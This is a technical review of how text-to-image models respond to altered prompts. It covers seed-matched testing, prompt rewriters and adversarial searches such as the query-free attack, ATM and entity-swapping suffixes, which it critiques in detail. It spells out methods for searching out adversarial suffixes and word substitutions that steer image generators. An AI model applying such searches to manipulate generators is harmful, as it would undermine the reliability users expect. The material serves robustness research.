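The original prompt succeeds 48 times and the reordered one 36 times. The result changes on 20 seeds, getting worse on 16 and better on 4. This is evidence of harm, since a split this uneven would arise about 1% of the time if the order made no difference to the success rate (exact McNemar test). The total number of changes is not evidence by itself, because two runs of the original prompt on fresh seeds, each with a 75% chance of success, would disagree about 24 times in 64.

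If the tester can't fix the seed, comparing the success rates of separate batches also works, as long as each batch has enough images.

A study that compares images with each other, as MetaLogic does, needs a different baseline. Let $M(c,c')$ be the share of mismatches between images from the two wordings, and let $M(c,c)$ and $M(c',c')$ be the shares between independent images from the same wording. The effect of the rewrite is then

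$$\Delta = M(c,c') - \frac{M(c,c)+M(c',c')}{2} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i (p_i - p'_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ and $p'_i$ are the shares of images with content $i$ under each wording. The logic is the same as in Gao and colleagues' MMD, which also compares differences across wordings with differences within them.

Suppose the original wording gives 75% correct images, 15% with two red objects and 10% with no bench, while the reordered wording gives 56%, 34% and 10%. About 52% of image pairs from different wordings will mismatch, compared with an average of 48% of pairs from the same wording. A 19-point drop in accuracy adds less than 4 points to the mismatch rate. Comparing images with each other also misses errors they share, because two images that both wrongly show a blue car and a red bench count as a match. Judging each image against the intended content is better.

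The judge should answer the same questions, in the same words, about both images. Scoring each image against its own prompt would also test whether the judge is sensitive to rewording. *PRSM* (2025) proposes a measure of how much paraphrasing the query changes CLIP's ranking of images, and *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* found that language-model judges often gave inconsistent verdicts when only the wording of their instructions changed.

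### When the product rewrites the prompt

A deployed product may rewrite a test prompt before it reaches the image model. OpenAI's image tool is one example. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* describes another, a rewriter for Imagen 4 models that is on by default.

A prompt rewriter can hide an image model's weakness by correcting a typo before the prompt reaches the model. It can also hide one by turning two prompts that list the car and the bench in opposite orders into the same sentence, because the reordering test then compares a prompt with itself.

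A rewriter can also cause failures. OpenAI's revised prompt for the cat and the otter specifies who wears the scarf, but it also describes both animals as cute and adds a warm, heartwarming style. Such additions are harmless in most pictures. But if a rewriter added a blue sky to one version of the car prompt and a red sunset to the other, the image model would have more colours to misplace, and those colours would differ between the versions. A rewriter that produces new text on every call can also change the image even when the seed stays the same.

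DALL-E 3 normally expands prompts, so for MetaLogic, Shen and colleagues put an instruction before each prompt to add no detail and use the prompt as it was. DALL-E 3 may not always have followed this instruction, so some of the difference between it and FLUX.1-dev could still come from rewriting.

Keeping the revised prompt helps to identify which model caused an error. If it reads "a blue car", the language model caused the error. If it correctly reads "a red car and a blue bench" but the picture shows a blue car, the image model caused the error. Google Cloud returns the revised prompt only when the original has fewer than 30 words, so this check isn't possible there for MetaLogic's longer position prompts.

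If the product allows it, the tester can run both the original and the altered prompt with rewriting on and off. If a typo causes failures only with rewriting off, the image model has a weakness that the rewriter compensates for, while failures that appear only with rewriting on suggest a problem in the rewriter. The documentation for Venice, a service that offers image generation, suggests another approach, which is to save the rewritten prompt once and reuse that exact text with rewriting off and a fixed seed. The tester can then alter the saved text and know that the image model received the change.

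## Searching for prompts that change the intended content

A search program can try thousands of changes that might spoil the picture, while a tester who misspells "bench" by hand tries only a few. The program needs a rule for which changes are allowed, a score for each altered prompt, and a way to choose what to try next. Three attacks on Stable Diffusion from 2023 differ in these choices.

| | Query-free attack | ATM | Entity swap |
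|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted change | Five characters | Any words except the object's name, or extra words | Five extra tokens |
| What the score rewards | An encoding far from the original prompt's | A picture in which a classifier doesn't recognise the object | An encoding near the target text's and far from the original's |
| Pictures generated during the search | None | One per step | None |
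| Aim | Any change, or the removal of a chosen object | Any failure to show the object | Replacement by a chosen object |

### Attacking the text encoder alone

Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, looked for damaging prompts without generating any pictures. Their search uses only CLIP, the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The prompt affects the picture only through its encoding, so an altered prompt with a very different encoding should also produce a different picture. If $f(x)$ is the encoding of the original prompt $x$, the search looks for the altered prompt $x'$ that gives

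$$\min_{x'} \cos\big(f(x), f(x')\big)$$

A cosine of 1 means the two encodings point in the same direction, and lower values mean they differ more. The search can add only five characters, and Zhuang and colleagues tried three ways of choosing them. A greedy search chooses one character at a time. A genetic algorithm repeatedly varies the best strings found so far. The third method uses CLIP's gradients to find promising characters.

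The attack can also target a single object. To remove a young man from a scene, the search first encodes pairs of sentences that differ only in that one mentions a young man. Some numbers in the encoding shift the same way in nearly every pair, and Zhuang and colleagues call these the steerable key dimensions. The search then compares the original and altered prompts on these numbers alone, so the rest of the scene should change less.

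Shahgir and colleagues imitated the attack by restricting their own search to ASCII characters. They could remove the young man from "a snake and a young man" and the flower from "a bee sitting on a flower", but they couldn't turn the flower into a leaf. They suspect that stray characters can disturb an encoding but can't add the information needed to draw something new.

Zhuang and colleagues trace the weakness to the text encoder. Abad Rocamora and colleagues later attacked SDXL with the same kind of search, then swapped in text encoders trained to resist character changes and attacked again. When the attack made one or more edits, the pictures matched the original captions clearly better with the new encoders, as measured by CLIPScore. The image network was the same in both cases, so the text encoder must account for at least part of the damage.

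### How ATM searches for words

Auto-attack on Text-to-image Models (ATM), by Du and colleagues, scores the picture itself rather than an encoding that stands in for it. It starts from the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Each class has a short prompt, "A photo of" followed by the class name, and a longer description written by GPT-4. ATM keeps the class name but may replace other words or add new ones. For example, it extended "a photo of a stingray" to "a photo of a stingray and a vulture".

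Words are hard to optimise because there is nothing between "vulture" and "bucket" for a gradient to follow. ATM gets around this by working with blends of words. For each position $k$ that it may change, it keeps a score $\omega_{k,i}$ for every word $i$ in the vocabulary and converts the scores into weights:

$$w_{k,i} = \frac{\exp\big((\omega_{k,i}+g_{k,i})/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\omega_{k,j}+g_{k,j})/\tau\big)}$$

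This is the Gumbel-Softmax distribution. The random numbers $g$ come from a Gumbel distribution and make the search try different words. The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the weight is spread across words, and near zero almost all of it goes to one word. Stable Diffusion receives the weighted average of the word vectors. Because this average changes smoothly with the scores, gradients can flow from the generated image back to the choice of words.

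A CLIP classifier then scores the picture for each of the 1,000 classes. If $h_y$ is the score of the requested class, the margin loss is

$$\ell_{\text{margin}} = \max\Big(0,\; h_y - \max_{i \neq y} h_i + \kappa\Big)$$

Reducing this loss lowers the score of the requested class relative to that of the highest-scoring other class. The loss reaches zero only when the other class's score is higher by $\kappa$, which Du and colleagues set to 30.

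Two more terms keep the altered prompt close to the original. The fluency constraint, CE, penalises words that a language model would not expect at that point in the sentence. The similarity constraint uses BERTScore, $S_{\text{BERT}}$, which compares the words of the two prompts in context. With weights $\lambda$ and $\gamma$, the search in effect minimises

$$\ell_{\text{margin}} + \lambda\,\text{CE} + \gamma\,(1 - S_{\text{BERT}})$$

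The paper's stated objective is to maximise the first term, but its algorithm uses gradient descent, which minimises it. Only minimising the term makes the requested object harder to recognise.

After 100 steps, ATM samples 100 prompts from its learned distribution. A prompt succeeds if the classifier's top prediction for the generated image is not the requested class. Du and colleagues report success rates of 91.1% on short prompts and 81.2% on long ones.

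The constraints lowered ATM's success rate on long prompts from 91.3% to 81.2%, but raised the similarity between the encodings of the original and altered prompts from 0.37 to 0.84. The fluency constraint alone accounted for most of both changes, giving a success rate of 81.7% and a similarity of 0.79. The published 81.2% came from a search of 100 steps, the best of three settings. Success was 68.7% with 50 steps and 67.2% with 150, and Du and colleagues attribute the decline after 100 steps to overfitting.

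### What ATM's success rate counts

Du and colleagues also tried random words, and they checked how well classifiers recognise pictures from unaltered prompts.

| | Short prompts | Long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Success with random words | 79.2% | 41.4% |
| Success with ATM | 91.1% | 81.2% |
| Unaltered prompt, one CLIP classifier misses the object | 18.0% | 21.2% |
| Unaltered prompt, three classifiers all miss it | 7.7% | 9.6% |
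| Success with ATM if all three must miss it | 91.1% | 81.8% |

Random words were enough to break most short prompts. ATM's search raised the success rate by 12 points on short prompts and 40 points on long ones. However, the comparison on long prompts is uneven because the random changes were smaller, with a similarity to the original prompts of 0.94, compared with 0.84 for ATM.

Ordinary classifier errors explain little of ATM's success. When Du and colleagues counted an image as a failure only if three classifiers missed the object, few images from unaltered prompts failed, but ATM's success rates barely changed. The rate on long prompts rose slightly, which is odd because a stricter rule should not raise it.

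A bigger problem is that each classifier assigns only one label to a picture. Suppose the model draws both a stingray and a vulture, as the altered prompt specifies. If the vulture is larger, the classifier may label the picture "vulture", and a faithful picture would then count as a successful attack. The other two classifiers could easily assign the same label. Checking separately whether the picture contains a stingray would avoid this. Du and colleagues also acknowledge that their loss encourages low-quality pictures, so some successes may be poor drawings of the right object.

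The paper divides the number of successful attacks by the 1,000 classes, but it doesn't specify how many of the 100 sampled prompts must succeed for a class to count. If one is enough, the rule is very lenient, because a class whose pictures fail 5% of the time would have a 99% chance of at least one failure in 100 independent tries. Random words succeeded on only 41.4% of long prompts, so either the rule was stricter or the random attack had fewer tries.

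Some of ATM's rewrites also change what the prompt asks for. One changed "conch snails" to "conch sharks", and another changed a mounted cannon to a "hand cannon". Both keep the class name, but a picture of a shark or a small gun matches the new wording reasonably well.

### Four failure patterns

Du and colleagues used ATM's prompts to investigate why the requested object disappears. They describe three patterns in the main paper and a fourth in the supplement.

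| Pattern | Example of a change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Different generation speeds | "Peak" becomes "peafowl" in a description of a mountain | A peafowl and no mountain |
| Similar coarse shapes | "And a snake" follows "a photo of a howler monkey" | The snake blends with other parts of the scene |
| Several meanings of a word | "And a traitor" follows "a photo of a warthog" | Something like a military vehicle or aircraft |
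| Position of the changed word | "Pistol" replaces "footwear" in a description of clogs | A pistol and no clogs |

Du and colleagues measure generation speed as how quickly the unfinished picture's structural similarity (SSIM) to the finished one rises over the generation steps. They propose that the faster object takes over the outline and the slower one never appears. To exclude effects from the rest of the sentence, they encoded "a photo of a mountain" and "a photo of a peafowl" separately and joined the encodings. Almost nothing of the mountain appeared. Speeds also varied widely across 1,000 pictures of different classes. But they don't test whether the faster object displaces the slower one in most pairs, so their proposal remains a hypothesis supported by one good example.

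The monkey and snake example extends the earlier finding about the salmon and the feather. The model tends to draw a howler monkey with a trunk, presumably a tree trunk, which resembles a snake even though the monkey looks nothing like one. An object can therefore blend with something the prompt never mentions. The warthog example is more like the bat and ball example. "Warthog" is also the nickname of an American attack aircraft, and "traitor" may have pushed the model towards that military sense.

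The evidence for the position pattern is weaker. When "pistol" replaced "Dutch" later in the same description, the model still drew clogs. But "a type of footwear" defines the object, while "Dutch" only describes where people wear it, so the two changes differ in more than position. Du and colleagues tried to remove this difference by listing a cat, a pistol and clogs in all six orders. In their final version of the pattern, either the earlier or the later replacement can have the stronger effect, depending on the nouns, so the pattern can't predict which object will disappear.

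ATM checks only whether one object is recognisable, so its patterns cover neglect, blending and replacement. They provide no direct evidence about colours appearing on the wrong objects.

### Swapping one object for another

Shahgir and colleagues tried to turn the backpack into a cabin with an entity-swapping attack that uses the text encoder to search for a five-token suffix.

Let $\mathcal{H}(x)$ be the encoding of prompt $x$, with the vectors from all 77 positions joined into one long vector. If $x^S$ is the input text and $x^T$ is the target text, the score is

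$$\mathcal{S}(x) = w_t \cos\big(\mathcal{H}(x^T), \mathcal{H}(x)\big) - w_s \cos\big(\mathcal{H}(x^S), \mathcal{H}(x)\big)$$

The first term rewards similarity to the target and the second penalises similarity to the input. Both weights are 1 in the main experiments. A sentence just before the equation in the paper reverses the two symbols, but that would make the search pull the prompt back towards the input text. The imitation of the query-free attack also supports the reading given here. To remove an object without replacing it, Shahgir and colleagues set $w_t$ to 0, which leaves only the penalty for similarity to the input.

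CLIP's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so there are roughly $3 \times 10^{23}$ possible suffixes of five tokens. The search can't score them all, so it repeats the following loop 100 times:

1. Use gradients to estimate, for each position in the suffix, how much every token in the vocabulary would raise the score.
2. Keep the $k$ most promising tokens for each position.
3. Make 512 new prompts by randomly placing some of these tokens in the suffix.
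4. Calculate the actual score of each new prompt and continue with the best one.

Single-token replacement, adapted from the language-model attack Greedy Coordinate Gradient, changes one position in each new prompt. Multiple-token replacement can change several positions at once. It replaces every token at first, and then the chance of replacing each one falls steadily to 25%. Shahgir and colleagues expected this method to suit CLIP, which is less sensitive to the relations between words than a large language model is.

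They ran each version ten times on each of their 100 handwritten pairs, using Stable Diffusion 2.1. Multiple-token replacement succeeded in 26.4% of its 1,000 attacks and single-token replacement in 24.4%. If the attacks were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −2 to +6 points, so the experiment doesn't show that replacing several tokens works better. On the automatically built COCO-Pairs, multiple-token replacement succeeded 18.9% of the time. Success on both sets depended strongly on the direction of the swap.

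The settings may also have favoured multiple-token replacement. The paper gives $k = 5$, but uses $k$ for both the suffix length and the number of candidates at each position. If the search kept five candidates at each of five positions, single-token replacement could produce at most 25 different prompts per step, and most of its 512 draws would be repeats. Replacing all five tokens would allow $5^5 = 3{,}125$ combinations.

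### When the suffix names the target

Many of the published suffixes contain the target word or a closely related one. To replace a dancing human with a robot, the search found a suffix that included "robot". It used "tortoise" to get a turtle, "pumpkin" to get a jack-o'-lantern and "porsche" to get a car. Shahgir and colleagues acknowledge that the search tends to include the target word, though they don't report how often.

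The score probably favors suffixes that include a word for the target. CLIP processes text from left to right, so a suffix can change only its own vectors and those of the end markers that fill the rest of the 77 positions. The score rises as these vectors become more similar to the ones at the same positions in the encoded target text, and adding a word for the target is a direct way to make them more similar.

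The prompt now contains two conflicting requests, the original one for a human dancing in the rain and a new one for a robot. The attack succeeds only if the robot appears and the human disappears. This looks much like Stable Diffusion's neglect of one object in ordinary prompts for two. The robot is arguably a reasonable response to the new prompt, and the clear error is the missing human.

The target word may not explain every success. In one case, the search replaced a guitar with a piano using "serendipity upright three bank piano". Shahgir and colleagues report that all five tokens were necessary, so "piano" alone was probably not enough. By contrast, "chained porsche" was enough to turn a red panda into a car.

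A simple control is to add the target word without any search. Suppose a tester wants a bicycle instead of the bench and generates 100 pictures for each of these imagined conditions:

| Text after "a red car and a blue bench" | Bench missing | Bench missing and bicycle present |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 0 |
| Five random words | 12 | 0 |
| "bicycle" | 41 | 35 |
| Searched suffix that includes "bicycle" | 46 | 40 |

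Here "bicycle" alone produces almost as many swaps as the searched suffix, and chance could easily explain the difference. The result is evidence of neglect, but there is little sign that the search found anything more. If "bicycle" alone had produced only 5 swaps, the other tokens in the suffix would clearly matter. Shahgir and colleagues don't report a control that uses the plain word alone.

They tried banning the target word by excluding its token before the search picks candidates. When they banned "castle" from an attack on "a backpack on a mountain", the search used "palace", "chateau" or "fort" instead. It also broke the word into pieces, as in "cast le" and "ca st le". They write that the ban didn't make the attack less effective, but they give no success rate for the attack with the ban in place.

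This shows only that the attack works without the exact token. A reader would recognise "chateau" or "cast le" as a request for a castle, so the two requests still conflict.

*On the Multi-modal Vulnerability of Diffusion Models* (2024) uses a stricter ban in a similar suffix attack. It removes the target's 20 closest synonyms from the vocabulary and excludes word fragments that could combine into made-up words. The targets, such as a dog or a bird, are also unrelated to the original prompt. Even so, related words can describe an object without being synonyms for it. For example, "turret", "moat" and "drawbridge" together suggest a castle fairly clearly.

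A longer list of banned words can't fully solve this. A better check is to show people the altered prompt without its picture and ask what they expect to see. If they expect a castle, the suffix is an oddly worded request for one. If they don't, but the model draws one anyway, the suffix works because of something particular to the model.

The objection also applies to ATM, because "and a vulture" explicitly names a second object. It is much weaker against the query-free attack. Stray characters don't normally name anything, so when adding a few of them removes a young man from the image, the encoder's fragility is a more convincing explanation.

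### Searches since 2025

*CAHS-Attack* (Xia, Dai and colleagues, 2025) still tests on an older model, Stable Diffusion 1.4. It minimises the same cosine similarity as the query-free attack and also needs only the text encoder. A genetic algorithm changes three characters inside the prompt, and then a tree search adds three more at the end, exploring possible endings one character at a time.

Xia and colleagues report no success rate. They measure the average CLIP similarity between prompts and pictures, and they reran older attacks for comparison.

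| Attack | Short prompts | Long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.279 | 0.318 |
| Query-free, greedy | 0.276 | 0.313 |
| Query-free, genetic | 0.257 | 0.318 |
| ATM | 0.269 | 0.331 |
| CAHS-Attack | 0.149 | 0.253 |

On long prompts, the query-free attack had almost no effect, and ATM's pictures scored higher than those from unaltered prompts. The second result is hard to reconcile with ATM's 81.2% success rate. The rerun may not have reproduced the original attack. Du and colleagues reported a Fréchet inception distance of 29.65 for ATM on long prompts, whereas Xia and colleagues obtained 16.34. This distance measures how far a set of pictures is from real photographs. Xia and colleagues don't specify whether the similarity score uses the original prompt or the altered one.

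The large drop for CAHS-Attack may come mainly from misspelling. ATM has to keep the object's name, but CAHS-Attack can damage it, and in one example "bicycle" becomes "bic)cle". A prompt like "A photo of a bicycle" has only one informative word, so damaging that word leaves the model with little information about what to draw. The paper's tests support this explanation. On short prompts, changing characters inside the prompt was enough to lower the score to 0.163, while the suffix search alone lowered it only to 0.259. Adding "###" after the character changes gave 0.160, almost as low as the 0.149 from adding the searched suffix instead.

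*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* included the newer FLUX-1.1-Pro, but it tested natural variations in wording and didn't search for the most damaging ones. FLUX's average CLIPScore barely changed, yet its robustness score was 94.73 out of 100. The robustness score penalises both increases and decreases, so scores for individual prompts probably rose or fell by about 5% and the changes cancelled out in the average. Some of this variation would occur even between two pictures generated from the same prompt. Li and colleagues found that in current diffusion transformers and multimodal generators, words meant only as lettering in the picture can alter the scene and become attached to the wrong objects.

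None of these studies reports a success rate for searched suffixes with harmless content on a diffusion transformer or a multimodal generator, and the 2023 designs would need changes to work on these models. A tester could still use the text encoder of an open model such as FLUX.2-dev to search for suffixes. But the model's shared attention layers keep changing the text vectors after encoding, so a large shift in the encoding might have little effect on the picture. ATM would have to compute gradients through a much larger generator. With a hosted commercial model such as GPT-Image-2, a tester has no access to gradients and must judge the pictures from each altered prompt, as in the typo search by Gao and colleagues. If a language model revises the prompt first, it may delete the suffix.

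## Whether better binding makes a model harder to attack

Suppose an attacker wants the red car in "a red car and a blue bench" to come out green, and adds the word "green" after "bench". One prediction is that a model with good attribute binding will keep the car red, because the prompt assigns red to the car and doesn't assign green to anything. A model that treats the prompt as a bag of words doesn't track which colour belongs to which object, so it may well make the car green.

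It is also reasonable to expect better binding to make a model easier to attack. A model that binds attributes well probably follows text well in general, including adversarial suffixes. If a search program finds a suffix that amounts to a request for a bicycle, such a model should be more likely to draw one.

A simple calculation shows how the two effects can combine when an attack swaps one object for another. Suppose the suffix names the target, and the model draws each named object with probability $a$, independently of the other. The swap succeeds only if the target appears and the original object doesn't:

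$$P(\text{swap}) = a(1-a)$$

This gives 16% when $a$ is 0.2, 25% when it is 0.5 and 9% when it is 0.9. A model would therefore become easier to attack as $a$ rose from 0.2 to 0.5, then harder as it rose from 0.5 to 0.9. The chance that the original object is missing, $1-a$, falls steadily from 80% to 10% over the same range. Assuming independence is a simplification, because objects compete for space in the picture. Still, the same improvement in a model can raise the success rate of a targeted attack and lower that of an untargeted one.

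### Attacks on nouns, adjectives and numbers

Shahariar and colleagues tested whether some kinds of word are harder to override than others. For each of six parts of speech, they chose 20 MS-COCO captions and wrote five targets per caption, each with one word replaced, which gave 100 pairs. A program proposed the new words, and an annotator replaced 97 of the 600 targets because they made little sense or were hard to picture.

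They then searched for ten-token suffixes against Stable Diffusion 1.5, first with no restrictions on tokens and then in a restricted search that excluded the target word and any piece of it but allowed synonyms. A pair counted as broken if any of five suffixes worked. All figures in the table are percentages. "Success" is the CLIP judge's result on all 100 pairs, and the other columns are human ratings of 15 pairs.

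| Word attacked | Success | People: fits target | People: fits original | Success, word banned | People: fits target, word banned | People: fits original, word banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | 65 | 87 | 13 | 51 | 73 | 27 |
| Proper noun | 40 | 53 | 47 | 31 | 47 | 53 |
| Adjective | 29 | 33 | 67 | 24 | 47 | 53 |
| Verb | 15 | 27 | 73 | 12 | 20 | 67 |
| Numeral | 13 | 13 | 20 | 11 | 13 | 20 |
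| Adverb | 3 | 7 | 93 | 1 | 0 | 87 |

The attack succeeded on more than twice as many noun pairs as adjective pairs, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The human ratings show the same order but are too few for finer comparisons. In the unrestricted attack, people judged that 33% of adjective pairs matched the target (about 5 of 15, with a 95% interval of 15% to 58%). When the target word was banned, that figure rose to 47%, while the success rate measured by CLIP fell. The rise is a difference of about two pairs, which is too small to show that the ban helped.

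Only some of the low rates in the table show that the model resisted the attack. For adjectives, people still matched the pictures from two thirds of the unrestricted attacks to the original prompt, so the model did resist. For numerals, only a third of the pairs fitted either text, which partly reflects Stable Diffusion's usual trouble with counting. Adverbs may seem resistant because their effects are hard to see in a picture. When Shahariar and colleagues changed "beautifully" to "partly" in "a bench that is beautifully shaded by a tree", the picture barely changed.

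### Blended colours

Attacks on adjectives often added the new attribute without removing the old one. An attempt to turn a purple grape green produced a grape of mixed colour, and some white swans came out both white and black. Attacks on nouns could leave both objects in the picture, as often happened when the attack tried to replace a car with a motorcycle. Verbs and numbers rarely mixed, since a person can't stand and lie down at once and a picture can't contain exactly three apples and exactly five.

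Shahariar and colleagues suggest that words which blend easily are easier to attack. But their stated goal is for the target to appear and the original to disappear, and a blended picture doesn't achieve that. For colours, blending looks more like a halfway stage. When the prompt asks for a white swan and the target is a black one, the suffix is strong enough to add black but too weak to remove white. An untargeted count would include some of these pictures, because the user didn't get the white swan they asked for, and would therefore make adjectives look less resistant.

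They also tried to explain the differences by counting "critical tokens", the suffix tokens an attack needs to succeed. Successful attacks on adverbs needed an average of 9.0 of the ten suffix tokens, and those on nouns needed 7.8. These counts don't explain why colours are harder to attack, because attacks on adjectives needed 7.9, almost the same as nouns, yet succeeded on fewer than half as many pairs. The counts also come only from successful attacks, so the adverb average is based on three attacks.

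A single suffix aimed at a blue cup also worked on prompts for red, yellow and orange cups, so it didn't depend on the colour it replaced. In another experiment, Shahariar and colleagues encoded the original prompt and the suffix separately, so that neither could affect the other's vectors, and then joined the two encodings. The pictures still matched the target. In these successful attacks, therefore, the suffix acts as a second request, and the image network resolves the conflict between it and the original prompt.

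Adding 5, 20 or 50 non-alphabetic characters to prompts with an adjective left the pictures unchanged. This fits the earlier finding that such characters can remove an object but not add a new one.

*Revealing Vulnerabilities in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Attacks* (2024) reports no successful prompts for a sketch or watercolour style when the attack could replace only adjectives and adverbs. This result concerns the parts of speech an attacker may change, so it provides little evidence of how reliably a model preserves a colour specified in the prompt.

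### Red cars that stayed red

Shahgir and colleagues had less success with colours. Every attempt to turn the car blue in "a red car on a city road" failed. They also list swaps between a red and a purple backpack, and between a white and a black swan, as difficult. They describe success on such adjectives as very low but give no overall rate. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the gap.

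| | Shahariar and colleagues | Shahgir and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
| Suffix length | 10 tokens | 5 tokens |
| Candidates for each position | 256 | 5, as printed |
| Judge | CLIP | InstructBLIP |
| Counting | Pairs broken by any of five suffixes | Share of suffixes that work |

The 29% for adjectives looks higher because a pair counts as broken if any one of its five suffixes works. If 29 of 100 pairs broke, then between 29 and 145 of the 500 suffixes worked, a rate of 6% to 29% per suffix. But the counting rule can't explain the result for the red car, because every suffix failed on that pair, and the score is then zero whether pairs or suffixes are counted.

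The choice of adjectives probably matters too. The 29% covers whatever adjectives appeared in the captions, and Shahariar and colleagues don't report colours separately. Shahgir and colleagues had high success in at least one direction between "a sapling" and "a towering tree", and between a roaring lion and a sleeping one. If many of the captions contained words like these, the rate for colours alone could be much lower than 29%.

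Even so, Shahariar and colleagues show a successful attack from "a white swan on a lake" to "a black swan on a lake", one of the pairs that Shahgir and colleagues found difficult. The adjective is the same in both studies, so another factor must also differ, and suffix length is a good candidate. The search rewards an encoding close to that of the whole target sentence. Ten tokens leave room to describe a bird as well as the colour black, which would make the suffix a complete second request for a black swan, while five tokens might describe only the colour. A search with 256 candidates for each position could also reach combinations that a search with 5 would not try.

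The two models also have different text encoders, and the judges might disagree about a half-black swan. The simplest check would be to run the ten-token search on the red car with Stable Diffusion 2.1, leaving the rest of Shahgir and colleagues' method unchanged.

One possible reason colours resist attack in both models is that a suffix can't change CLIP's vectors for earlier words. The vector for "car" in "a red car" therefore keeps whatever information about "red" it contains. To draw a blue car, the image network would have to use that vector but ignore its information about "red", whereas to draw a horse instead, it could ignore the vector altogether. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it can't be the whole explanation, because "roaring lion" has the same structure and that attack worked in at least one direction.

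### Why a swap can work in only one direction

The difficulty of a swap can depend on its direction as well as on colour. Many noun swaps succeed in one direction and fail in the other. With Stable Diffusion 2.1, 60% of attacks turned a human dancing in the rain into a robot, but none turned the robot into a human. A plane in a sunset sky became a hot air balloon in 80% of attacks, and the reverse never worked. Other pairs gave similar results in both directions. Swaps between a man and a woman reading in a library succeeded 70% and 50% of the time, and swaps between a dragon and a knight beside a treasure chest failed both ways.

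Shahgir and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between attack success and the difference in predictability between the target and original sentences, as measured with a language model. They had expected natural-sounding targets to be easier to reach. The model's base success rate on the target was a slightly better predictor, with a correlation of 0.28. The best single predictor was how close the target is to the model's default.

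They define the default by removing the noun. Asked for "a ____ swimming in an aquarium", with a padding token in the gap, Stable Diffusion strongly favours a turtle, although most people would probably say a fish. Accordingly, 90% of attacks turned a fish into a turtle and none turned a turtle into a fish. The measure compares text encodings:

$$\Delta_2 = \cos\big(\mathcal{H}(x^T), \mathcal{H}(x^B)\big) - \cos\big(\mathcal{H}(x^S), \mathcal{H}(x^B)\big)$$

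Here $x^T$ is the target, $x^S$ is the original prompt and $x^B$ is the sentence with the gap. Shahgir and colleagues report that attacks succeed more often when $\Delta_2$ is negative, which they explain by saying that targets near the default are easier. As written, the formula fits the reported signs only if "cos" means cosine *distance*, which is small when two encodings are alike. If it meant cosine similarity, as it does in their attack score, a target near the default would make $\Delta_2$ positive. Swapping $x^T$ and $x^S$ would also fix the formula, but the measure's name, Baseline Distance Difference, suggests that "cos" is a distance.

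The correlation between $\Delta_2$ and success is −0.39, so this measure alone accounts for about 15% of the variation. Combining it with the base success rate gives a clearer separation. In the table, a target counts as easy to draw if the unattacked model gets it right at least 90% of the time.

| Target easy to draw? | Target nearer the default? | HQ-Pairs: number | HQ-Pairs: success | COCO-Pairs: number | COCO-Pairs: success |
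|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 27 | 60.0% | 239 | 34.9% |
| Yes | No | 31 | 17.1% | 226 | 21.3% |
| No | Yes | 23 | 17.4% | 260 | 12.9% |
| No | No | 19 | 4.7% | 274 | 8.7% |

The handwritten HQ-Pairs give the wider spread, but each group contains at most 31 pairs, and the ten attacks on a pair tend to succeed or fail together. COCO-Pairs is much larger and shows the same pattern less strongly. In that dataset, how easy the target was to draw mattered more than how close it was to the default. The average success rate across groups was 28% for easy targets and 11% for the rest, compared with 23% for targets nearer the default and 14% for the others.

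The base success rate matters partly because it limits how often a suffix can succeed. If a model draws a target correctly only half the time when asked for it directly, a suffix that worked just as well would pass the three-of-five rule only half the time. But this limit can't explain the whole drop on HQ-Pairs. The base rate averaged 82% over all 100 targets, so the harder ones must have averaged between 57% and 71%. A suffix as good as the target sentence would still succeed on more than half of them. That would cut the success rate by less than half, but it fell from 60% to 17%.

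These results lend some support to the prediction that a more capable model may be easier to steer. The attack worked best on targets the model could already draw well, and a better model can draw more targets well. But the results compare prompts on a single model. A new model might draw the target better and also be better at keeping the original object in the image, so the success rate could rise or fall.

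If defaults affect colours as they do objects, it should be easier to turn a green strawberry red than to turn a red one green. A car has a much weaker default colour, so the default might not make the swap between red and blue easier in either direction. Testing familiar and unfamiliar colours separately would show whether colour words are hard to attack in general or only when the target colour is unusual for the object.

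### What the suffix attacks don't measure

None of these results measures attribute binding directly. "A red car on a city road" and "a white swan on a lake" each have one main object and one colour, and binding becomes difficult when another object could take the colour. If the attack turns the white swan black, the black comes from the suffix, not from another object in the user's prompt. A model that mixes up the colours of a car and a bench might still resist a suffix on a prompt with only a car.

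Some of the prompts contain two objects, such as a dragon and a treasure chest, but no attributes that the model could swap between them. Attacks on these prompts test whether the objects still appear in the image.

The base success rate doesn't measure binding either. For "a horse swimming in a lake", it depends on how well the model draws horses and lakes. Shahgir and colleagues also use the rate for the *target* prompt to predict whether an attack will succeed, whereas the prediction about binding concerns the original prompt, where the model has to keep the red on the car. A high base rate on "a red car and a blue bench" would be more relevant, provided the rate for the swapped prompt was high too.

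Other robustness studies leave the same gap. Shen and colleagues tested reworded prompts that contained no colours, and *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* scored altered prompts with CLIPScore, which can miss colours on the wrong objects. No published study seems to have correlated binding with attack success on the same models. The title of *Unveiling the Attribute Misbinding Threat in Identity-Preserving Models* (2025) indicates that misbinding can also have safety consequences.

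### Evidence from comparing models

*MMDT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a broad test of trustworthiness that included eight image generators, comes closest to a comparison across models. For each kind of content, it took altered prompts that had fooled certain surrogate models and gave them to the other models. The alterations included adversarial suffixes and typos. Robust accuracy is the share of these prompts that a model still drew correctly.

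In another part of the benchmark, misleading but harmless text comes before the request. For example, one prompt has a passage about various oven shapes, followed by a request for a square oven. These prompts resemble the situation in the two predictions, since the model has to separate the words that describe the picture from the rest. The table compares accuracy on these prompts and on difficult natural prompts. Both figures are averages over objects, counts, attributes, positions and actions.

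| Model | Natural prompts | Misleading text | Objects under attack | Attributes under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 18.3 | 30.4 | 74.2 | 68.4 |
| Dreamlike | 17.2 | 32.0 | 75.4 | 63.0 |
| Openjourney | 16.5 | 28.4 | 75.3 | 58.6 |
| DF-IF | 21.5 | 30.6 | 81.5 | 61.5 |
| DALL·E 2 | 23.6 | 29.2 | 77.0 | 55.7 |
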